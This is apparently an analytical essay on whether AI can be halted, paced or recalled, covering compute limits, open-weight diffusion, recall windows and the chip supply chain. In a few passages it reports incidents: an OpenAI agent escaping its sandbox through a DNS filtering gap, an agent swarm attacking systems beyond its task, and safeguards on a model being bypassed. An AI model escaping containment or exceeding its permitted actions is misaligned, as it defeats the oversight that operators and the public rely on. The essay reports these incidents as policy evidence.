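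Barnett and colleagues then explain the apparent exceptions. The United States could nearly give up building nuclear power stations because coal, gas and oil did the same job for about the same price. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, so one generation of abstinence is weak evidence that a technology can be prevented. They regard nuclear weapons as the real test because nothing else comes close to their power, and many countries built and kept them. They add three other failures: Catholic monarchies could not contain the printing press, Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from being copied abroad, and the United States could not restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. They argue that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, and that AI could in principle do any task, so a country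 that refused it would soon fall far behind.

The argument fits the four successful rollbacks fairly well, since dependence was at least partly low in all of them. The older failures are weaker evidence of what governments could do together, because each was an attempt by one country or one group of allies, against rivals with strong reasons to help the technology spread. Nuclear weapons are the only case on the list with both broad international limits and a physical bottleneck. The established powers kept their bombs, but most other programmes ended without producing one.

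Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, makes a more basic objection in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that nothing could disprove the Mechanize position. Its defenders can say that any technology people adopt must have offered a decisive advantage, and that any they leave alone can't have been important. The objection is fair unless someone can measure the advantage beforehand. That may be possible for AI, since companies' spending gives some idea of what they think it is worth.

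Drago also points out that people can create substitutes on purpose. Fossil fuels long had no good substitute, until governments and investors paid for renewable energy while it could not yet compete. DuPont's work on replacements for CFCs followed a similar course. Drago hopes that AI tools which assist workers could become a substitute for AI that replaces them. Such tools might make a ban on some kinds of automation easier to bear, but they would hardly help a general rollback, because they are also AI.

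### What each argument would rule out

| | Spread of knowledge | Rivalry between states | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model withdrawal | Only for open-weight models | No | No, if a similar model is available |
| Use ban | No, though evasion is easier | Mainly for military uses | Only for valuable uses without substitutes |
| Frontier halt | Not while training needs scarce chips | Yes, without verification and perhaps enforcement | A permanent halt, but not a delay |
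| General rollback | Yes, unless the chips go too | Yes, without verification and perhaps enforcement | Yes, while people depend on AI |

A recent case shows why it matters whether a rollback targets a model or a capability. In June 2026, Amir writes, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. Amir rightly treats this as evidence that capabilities survive a halt, but the order did take the models out of service.

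Amir sees the most room for agreement in bans on particular uses of AI. He wants a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, and direct lines between the major powers for when an automated system raises an alarm. He thinks these limits need no trust, because each side gains from them whatever the other does, and an army that lets its machines escalate a conflict endangers itself first. This seems right for the direct lines but more doubtful for the rule on lethal force. Amir also says that AI shortens decisions in a crisis from hours to minutes, and a commander who expects the enemy's machines to fire first has a reason to stop requiring human authorisation.

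Mechanize concedes in its essay that "delaying or regulating" a technology may be possible, even if giving it up is not. This concession is the most important part of the essay for a frontier halt, because MIRI's draft proposes only a delay. Someone could accept the essay's whole argument about value and still support the draft.

### How far inevitability depends on belief

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) study predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. They find that confident forecasts depend on questions technical expertise cannot settle. Forecasters must assume that a machine can be intelligent and that we would recognise its intelligence, decide how far back in history to look for trends, and judge whether progress will speed up, hold steady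 or stall.

They describe a dispute in which two people drew different conclusions from much of the same data. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees exponential growth throughout the history of technology. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks many of the same trends are S-curves that will level off. Modis's method has produced wrong forecasts too. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent.

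Sources also disagree about why the encryption controls of the 1990s ended. Barnett and colleagues say they collapsed because software spread over the internet, while Kapoor and Narayanan attribute their end to court rulings and executive branch decisions. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, people who opposed the law got it changed, and a different court or president might have kept it for longer.

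Progress since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025 has made it much harder to doubt that AI will transform society. Not every step is inevitable, though, because governments can still decide what to do with a powerful technology. Their paper is about whether AGI must arrive, not whether people could give up the AI they already have, so it is a better reply to Mechanize than to Amir.

They also warn that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was and raced to be first. In the toy example, the frightened state stops if it thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to stop, but carries on if it thinks the chance is 80 per cent, even though nothing else has changed. Governments that consider a halt hopeless are also unlikely to fund the inspection methods that might make one possible.

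Drago notes that the Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and asks why an inevitable future should need recruits. The founders can answer that they want to hasten that future, as they openly say. But if a company can hasten it, others can presumably delay it, and the timing may matter a great deal to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time.

Changing expectations would have the most effect on frightened rivals and little effect on a state that wants to win. It could be dangerous if one side wrongly believed that the other had stopped.

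## The case that only some parts of AI can be reversed

Some people accept that nobody will get back the models already on private hard drives and that the capabilities companies have released will stay. They still think governments can do a good deal about AI, because a few states could slow growth at the frontier and legislators can ban particular uses. Hardly anyone has argued for the whole position in one place. Its parts come from writers on AI safety, the head of an AI company, and laws aimed at a single use.

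### Restraint by one actor or by many

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses the frontier part at length in his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He uses "capability restraint" to mean deliberate limits on how fast developers build more powerful AI. He wants the world to at least have that option in case the evidence of danger gets stronger, and he calls creating it "building the brakes". The essay is almost entirely about systems that don't exist yet.

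A single company or country can restrain itself in two ways. If it is ahead, it can "burn" its lead by slowing down and spending the extra months on safety. It can also drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Neither requires anyone else's agreement or a new authority. But a leader can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months for the United States over China. An actor that drops out still faces the danger from everyone who stays in.

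That is why Carlsmith thinks many actors would have to slow down together. He is fairly hopeful that this could work within one country. A law could require each company to submit a safety case, a detailed argument that its next system is safe, and wait for a neutral regulator to approve it. Builders of aircraft and nuclear power stations already work under similar rules. The companies could still compete and keep their methods secret from one another.

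The same arrangement would be harder to run between countries because no neutral regulator exists. Inspectors could not judge an American safety case without seeing the methods behind it, and the US government would assume that some inspectors would pass those methods to China. Leaked methods could help secret projects catch up, which would shorten the time gained by the agreement. The rivals could avoid this problem by sharing everything, but the leading country would be very unlikely to agree. They could also stop without a procedure for restarting, which Carlsmith considers a serious flaw in a policy. He still thinks cooperation is worth trying, partly because two states that both fear a catastrophe may each prefer to go slowly if the other does.

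### How long control of compute would last

Carlsmith counts compute as real leverage for much the same reasons as MIRI, but he is less sure how long it would last as algorithms improve. He relies on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developers stopped and a rogue project continued with a tenth of their compute, it could match them after 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would need 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the two-year figure could be as low as 17 months or as high as nearly four years.

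A halt would probably slow the improvement in algorithms, because researchers would have less compute for experiments, but AI that does research could speed that improvement up. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining the halt for at least a few years, especially if it tightened its compute limits as algorithms improved. He doubts that it could do so for decades, and for the same reason he thinks a decision never to build superintelligence won't be available in practice.

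Even "a few years" depends heavily on how fast the compute requirement falls. If it falls 60-fold a year, as MIRI's December 2025 analysis suggested it might, a project with a tenth of the leaders' compute would catch up in about seven months. A coalition that wanted a two-year delay would have to keep every rogue project below 1/3,600 of the leaders' compute. It could also try to slow algorithmic research, but Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to be highly confident that research had slowed "extremely scary", and much worse than tracking chips.

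### What a slowdown could damage

The harm Carlsmith worries about most is concentrated power. A national regulator can stop an AI project without owning any AI, just as the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building them. Under an international slowdown, however, countries might merge their efforts into a single project, or one state might gain enough military superiority to force the rest to comply. Either way, a few people could end up controlling the world's most powerful AI, and preventing that is one of the reasons people give for restraint.

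He lists other harms too. Democracies might slow down more than authoritarian states and lose their lead. A badly designed attempt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress might also build up during the pause and then arrive faster than society could adapt.

Delay does harm even when everyone complies, because it postpones whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at 0.75 per cent a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or ruins its future for good) from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent a year. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay would have to reduce the risk from uncontrolled AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that reduction each year for some years, though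 perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive today, concludes that delay would be worthwhile for a few years at most.

The two differ over future generations, but both calculations depend on how quickly the risk falls during the delay. A pause in which researchers learned nothing would have drawbacks and no benefits, however dangerous AI was at the start. This argument supports a temporary slowdown but doesn't support giving AI up.

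### Two plans for pacing

In 2026 several people in the field began talking about "pacing" the frontier. Amodei did so in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

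Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they could examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states, to the extent they could verify it. Amodei thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

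The plan's timetable is a problem because the second and third steps, which would do the slowing, need legislation and diplomacy, and each usually takes at least the 6 to 12 months Amodei mentions. Outside evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they do not slow anything down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed an American law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" there, a few weeks before he gave a global pause his conditional support.

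The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, had published a domestic version of the plan in August. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the American government four options, which they put together in about a week and call tentative.

The simplest option is a pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to run models for outside customers. A looser rule would reserve at least 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, which would discourage them from using that research as cover for building stronger models.

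Another approach would restrict the AI that companies use to automate their own research, for example to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Lifland and colleagues in principle prefer a cap on risk, with independent assessors estimating how much risk each company creates, but this is also the hardest option to run well. Their example is a cap of 1 per cent existential risk per month, which would add up to about 11 per cent for a company that stayed at the limit for a year.

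They argue that Washington could impose a pause today with little preparation, and that the pause would also slow China. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would give them less to copy. This effect would last only while China is behind, and it would be weaker for a Chinese company that developed better methods of its own.

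Neither plan would roll AI back. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and the AI Futures Project's strictest option goes no further than a halt. A halt might even entrench existing AI, because companies could use their chips only to serve more of it to more people.

Critics of Amodei's plan also asked who would set the pace. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares publicly. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A leading company does gain if a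 slowdown preserves its lead. That is a good reason to have a government or an independent body set the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are a mistake.

### Removing a use, and part of a skill

The European Union has just removed one use of AI from its market, at least in law. According to the European Commission's December 2026 notice *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, the EU now prohibits "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The ban took effect on 2 December and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Legislators added it to the EU's AI Act in an amendment that came into force in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* notes that the same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The contrast suggests that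 it is much easier to ban something few people will defend.

The ban is only days old, so nobody can yet measure its effect. It gives regulators grounds to act against companies that offer such apps to Europeans. General image generators remain legal, as they should, because people use them for many harmless purposes. Image models that anyone can download also remain on people's computers, and people can still use them to make fake nudes in private.

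Even so, an imperfect ban on fake nudes may do more good than the American ban on CFC spray cans did. Damage to the ozone layer depended on the total amount of CFCs released, so growth in other uses cancelled out the effect of the ban. A fake nude harms the person in it, so if a ban makes such images rarer, fewer people suffer, however much the rest of the AI industry grows.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to remove part of a capability instead. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had taken cyberattack material out of the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above the previous model's 33 per cent.

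The removal therefore took away 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. It looks more effective when measured by failures, since the released model fails 19 per cent of the test, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5 per cent. That difference matters for an attack that needs many steps in a row to succeed. But most of the skill survived, probably because hacking draws on the same knowledge of software as ordinary programming. A company that wanted to remove the rest might have to make the model worse at the work its customers pay for.

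Strictly speaking, this was restraint, because Moonshot limited the model before releasing it. The public still got a better hacking tool than it had before, though a weaker one than it might have had. Moonshot had only one chance to limit the model, because it made the weights public on 4 November. Anyone who has downloaded them can try to train the missing skill back in.

### OpenAI stops and restarts

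OpenAI had much more control over its own unreleased models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company first paused frontier training in August 2026, after one of these models escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

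The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), described what led OpenAI to pause training a frontier model again. An agent working on an information-retrieval task tried to reach a search engine and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot outside the sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company abandoned that training run and said it would begin a new one with more safeguards. ChatGPT and the service that other businesses build on kept running.

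During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes and fixed the flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that by November the company had a system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

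OpenAI's pause shows that a single company can stop frontier training quickly, without a treaty and without cutting off its customers. It can restart just as easily. OpenAI still had its chips, staff and methods after eleven days, and a successor to the delayed model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market before the end of the year. Nothing happened at OpenAI to make resuming expensive, whereas redesigning equipment made it expensive to return to CFCs, so the pause is little evidence of whether a company would stay stopped.

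According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI later said the pause had also put it at a competitive disadvantage, and called for shared rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards worked before passing agreed levels of capability. Carlsmith sees this disadvantage as the weakness of restraint by one actor. A company may accept it for eleven days after an embarrassing failure, but would find a year-long pause much harder to justify to its investors.

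### The models already in circulation

An obvious objection is that slowing frontier development does nothing about the AI already in circulation. Criminals who have Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep using it during a pause at OpenAI. Existing models may even become more dangerous without new frontier training, as users learn to combine them with other software and cheaper chips let people run more copies.

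Defenders of pacing can answer that future open-weight models will come from today's frontier models, so if no leading company has trained a model with a given capability, nobody will soon be able to download one that has it. Preventing a capability from being developed is far easier than recalling it. The dangers that Carlsmith and Amodei fear most, such as a swarm of agents that nobody can shut down, also come from systems more capable than those now available to the public.

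They can add that slower progress at the frontier would give hospitals, banks and power companies more time to defend themselves with well-built AI before attackers get stronger AI. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for protecting people against careless or malicious AI. Kapoor and Narayanan want the same defensive work without the limits on access, so the two camps could cooperate on much of it.

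This answer works for capabilities that nobody has released yet. For those already released, the middle position relies on defence, which may not keep up. Carlsmith acknowledges that the risk of a biological catastrophe could rise during a slowdown, as AI gives more people the relevant skills faster than protection improves. He treats this as one argument for pausing earlier, if there is a pause at all.

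## How many hold the capability, and whether copies can be recalled

Most people use AI through a company's servers and have no copy of their own, so the company can cut off their access. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it suspended its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US government had barred only foreign nationals from using them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

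South Africa's bombs had a single holder. For AI, the number depends on how good a model has to be before it counts.

### From three companies to anyone with a hard drive

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score for each model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 169 points, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. A Google model released in early September had scored only 157, so a strict count in September would have found only two companies at the frontier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) have since reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic moved ahead again with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. All three companies are American, so one government could give orders to all of them.

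At least seven other companies can build models that trail the leaders by only months. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese, Amazon and Meta are American, and Mistral is French. Unlike the three leaders, they all publish the weights of at least some of their strong models. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models and says there are far more providers of open ones.

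Three large open-weight models came out within about five weeks in late 2026. In late October, Mistral put the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on the model-sharing website Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Moonshot followed on 4 November with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model (Amazon, 2026). Anyone with an internet connection and enough storage can now download all three.

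Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). That cluster is small by leading companies' standards, so more firms could probably join this group. The cluster is also 250 times the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft agreement, before accounting for the greater speed of Mistral's newer chips. Such an agreement could therefore stop the group from growing, but it would not affect the models already released.

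Each time a government or company withdraws a closed model, it gives other users a reason to switch to models that cannot be withdrawn. Mistral is selling Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*), and Amazon writes that open weights put customers in control. The June suspension must have strengthened this argument.

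### Why inspectors cannot count weights like uranium

Inspectors could compare the uranium South Africa declared with its plant's likely output, because any missing uranium had to be somewhere else. Chemical weapons inspectors could watch a tonne of nerve agent burn and know that the world had a tonne less of it.

Neither method works for weights. Copying leaves the original intact, so there is no fixed total to compare with a declaration, and watching someone delete one copy reveals nothing about the others. Copying is also easy. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, or 1.4 terabytes with each weight rounded to four bits, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The smaller version fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in just over three hours.

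Nobody keeps a register of who has these files. A website can count its own downloads, but it cannot track what people do with the files afterwards, including whether they pass them on by hard drive or through file-sharing networks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model, but permanently lose these controls if they release the weights. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but users with the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times.

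### An attempt to take a model back

The American company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and later took down the weights, but people had already copied them. The model's training images came from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web links to captioned pictures that the German non-profit LAION had compiled.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. It recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. LAION took the list offline within days. In August 2024 it published a version with 2,236 suspect links removed and urged people who had the old list to switch, but it had no way to make them do so.

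Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in the same week and described this as the planned retirement of an old research model. Other users soon put a copy back on the site. Copies on private computers and the many variants people had made by training the model further also stayed in circulation. The model is only about four gigabytes, and an ordinary gaming computer can run it.

The deletion removed the official source and probably little else. Runway did not try very hard, since it never asked anyone else to delete their copies. A government could have made the model harder to find by threatening websites with prosecution, but it could not have removed the private copies.

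In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them online within about a week. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that helped people download them. More than three years later, the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture, linked to a copy of LLaMA that a different account had posted on Hugging Face.

### Copying a model through its answers

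A developer can reproduce much of what a closed model does without seeing its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. The answers may include worked solutions, which are much richer training material than most internet text, so the second model can reach a given level with less effort than the first. It learns mainly the skills the questions covered.

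The owner of the stronger model can forbid distillation in its terms of service, limit how many questions each customer asks and close suspicious accounts. Distillation is still hard to prevent completely, because each question can look like one from an ordinary customer. Some Chinese companies already distill American models, as Lifland and colleagues noted.

If Anthropic withdrew Claude, nobody could collect any more of its answers, but developers would keep the answers they already had and the models they had trained on them. Once a closed model has been on sale for a few months, some open-weight models may already be partial copies of it.

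### How many months a capability stays recallable

If an open-weight model matches a closed one *m* months after the closed model's release, the owners of closed models have about *m* months in which to withdraw that level of capability. After that, they can withdraw only their own products. If a company keeps a model for its own staff for *k* months before selling access, this period is about *k* + *m* months, and perhaps longer, because competitors can't distil or imitate a model they can't access. A thief who copied the weights could end the period at once.

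In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured *m* with a general index of AI ability. For each open-weight release, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days between them. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index, while AISI used only tests of hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, separated tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

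| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General | The best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
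| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, public questions | Leading open models | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, secret questions | Leading open models | 8 to 10 months |

The window for recall therefore lasts between two and ten months. By Raschka's dates, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 around 1 September 2026, when a few American companies could still have removed AI of that standard from public use. Moonshot published an equally strong model on 4 November, after which they no longer could. Claude Fable 5.2 was still well ahead of every open-weight model on 3 December, with 368 points on Raschka's index against Kimi's 337. If open-weight models catch up with it after two to six months, as several flagship releases have done, its level of ability will also become impossible to recall in the first half of 2027.

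Some published figures make the window for withdrawing a capability look longer because they count back from the present, not from the day the weights were released. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rated the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as level with those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. But Lambert dates GLM-5.3 to August, and it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March. The owners of closed models therefore had about five months to withdraw that level of skill.

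The difference between public and secret test results suggests that the real window may be longer than most comparisons imply, because developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. Amazon's results show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On a programming test that Amazon built from its own work and kept out of training, Kimi scored 58.6 per cent and Opus 85.3. Amazon's own model did best among the open-weight ones on this second test, so that ranking deserves some caution, but the closed models' large lead fits the wider evidence.

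Governments might particularly want to recall AI models that can hack, but Z.ai cannot recall its open-weight models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to work out how to attack the flaws they repaired. It produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

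It was probably already too late to withdraw the capability when the American government acted in June. Its order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an attack. Anthropic then tested eight less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Moonshot had already released the weights of Kimi K2.6, a closely related model. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was not unusually dangerous, and the test covered only a minor skill. The company still describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and the suspension made that stronger capability unavailable for a time.

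### Who could make the window longer

A company or government can act within a window of a few months. The June order, for example, took effect three days after the models' release. A treaty is likely to take much longer, since even the Montreal Protocol came more than two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. All the companies at the frontier would also have to withdraw their models, or customers would move to any that remained available.

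Governments could gain time by preventing or delaying the release of new weights. Only a few companies train strong open-weight models, which makes restricting releases seem more feasible than controlling the millions of people who may download them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would have gained little time anyway, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and Amazon continued, the lag on Raschka's index would rise from about two months to about six. China would have to agree to this, and it would somewhat hurt companies that attract users by giving their models away.

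AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, not to recall copies. Companies that can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. This preparation doesn't require rivals to cooperate, but it has to be repeated for every new generation of models.

### Having the weights and running them

Someone who has a copy of a large model may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at each step, which saves a lot of computation, but the computer normally has to keep all of them in fast memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Even the compressed version of Kimi would need 18 H100s, which would cost about $560,000 at the price Scher and colleagues gave for 2025. Their draft agreement would let people keep 16 chips without supervision,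 two fewer than the compressed version needs.

Most people who download Kimi K3.1 Pro can't run it at a useful speed on their own equipment. They have to rent chips or use a hosting company, which could refuse to serve them. Governments could order hosting companies to drop a model, and many casual users would then lose access, even though the weights would still be in circulation.

This protection is weaker for smaller models. Compressed versions of Mistral Large 4 (1 trillion parameters) and Ergo (1.1 trillion) would each need about seven H100s, and a standard server has eight. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a warning that Ergo may be awkward to run at first because Amazon designed it for its own chips, but engineers can usually solve such problems. Developers also keep fitting more ability into small models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that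 models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less earlier. If that is still true, a capability can be downloaded after a few months and run at home within about a year.

The number of chips that someone with the weights has still limits how much damage or good they can do. A small group of criminals can run a handful of agents on one server, but a swarm of many thousands, like the one Amodei fears, would need a data centre. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Those two governments could not get the weights back, but they could decide who has enough chips to use them at scale.

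## Whether chip makers could play the part that CFC makers played

In the 1980s a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could limit production by regulating those companies. DuPont, the largest, resisted limits for a decade and backed them once it expected to profit from the replacements. The AI chip industry is even more concentrated. At several stages of production a single company does nearly all the work, and nobody outside China can make a leading chip without that company.

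The two industries are also structured differently. CFC producers sold the same products, so if one had stopped, its competitors could have sold more. AI chips are made in stages by different companies, each dependent on the one before, so a government that closed a single stage could hold up all the later ones. Judged by concentration alone, chips should be easier to control than CFCs were.

### How an AI chip is made

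Most chip designers own no factory. The five largest are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, which had together shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia sold about half of them, but its chips are more powerful than most, so they supplied over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use. Google came second and is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter.

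A factory then prints the design onto silicon with light. The finest patterns, with features smaller than a virus, need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Factories also need many other kinds of equipment. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* cites a US government estimate that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have 90 per cent of the market for all chipmaking equipment.

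TSMC manufactures AI processors for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, mostly in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep it running. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI thinks memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025.

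Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Almost all advanced AI chips go through this step in Taiwan, so researchers have been able to use customs records to trace where the chips go next (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Most go to data centres in the United States, where the owners run their own models or rent the chips out. The United States acquired 78 per cent of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

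| Step | Main companies | States with most influence | What would happen if it closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States, China | Factories could go on making existing designs |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States | Factories could not add advanced capacity, but existing machines would run until they needed parts |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, United States | Almost all production outside China would stop |
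| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Production would stop once stocks ran out |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Production would stop |
| Data centres | Cloud companies and AI developers | United States, China | Chips already sold would stop working |

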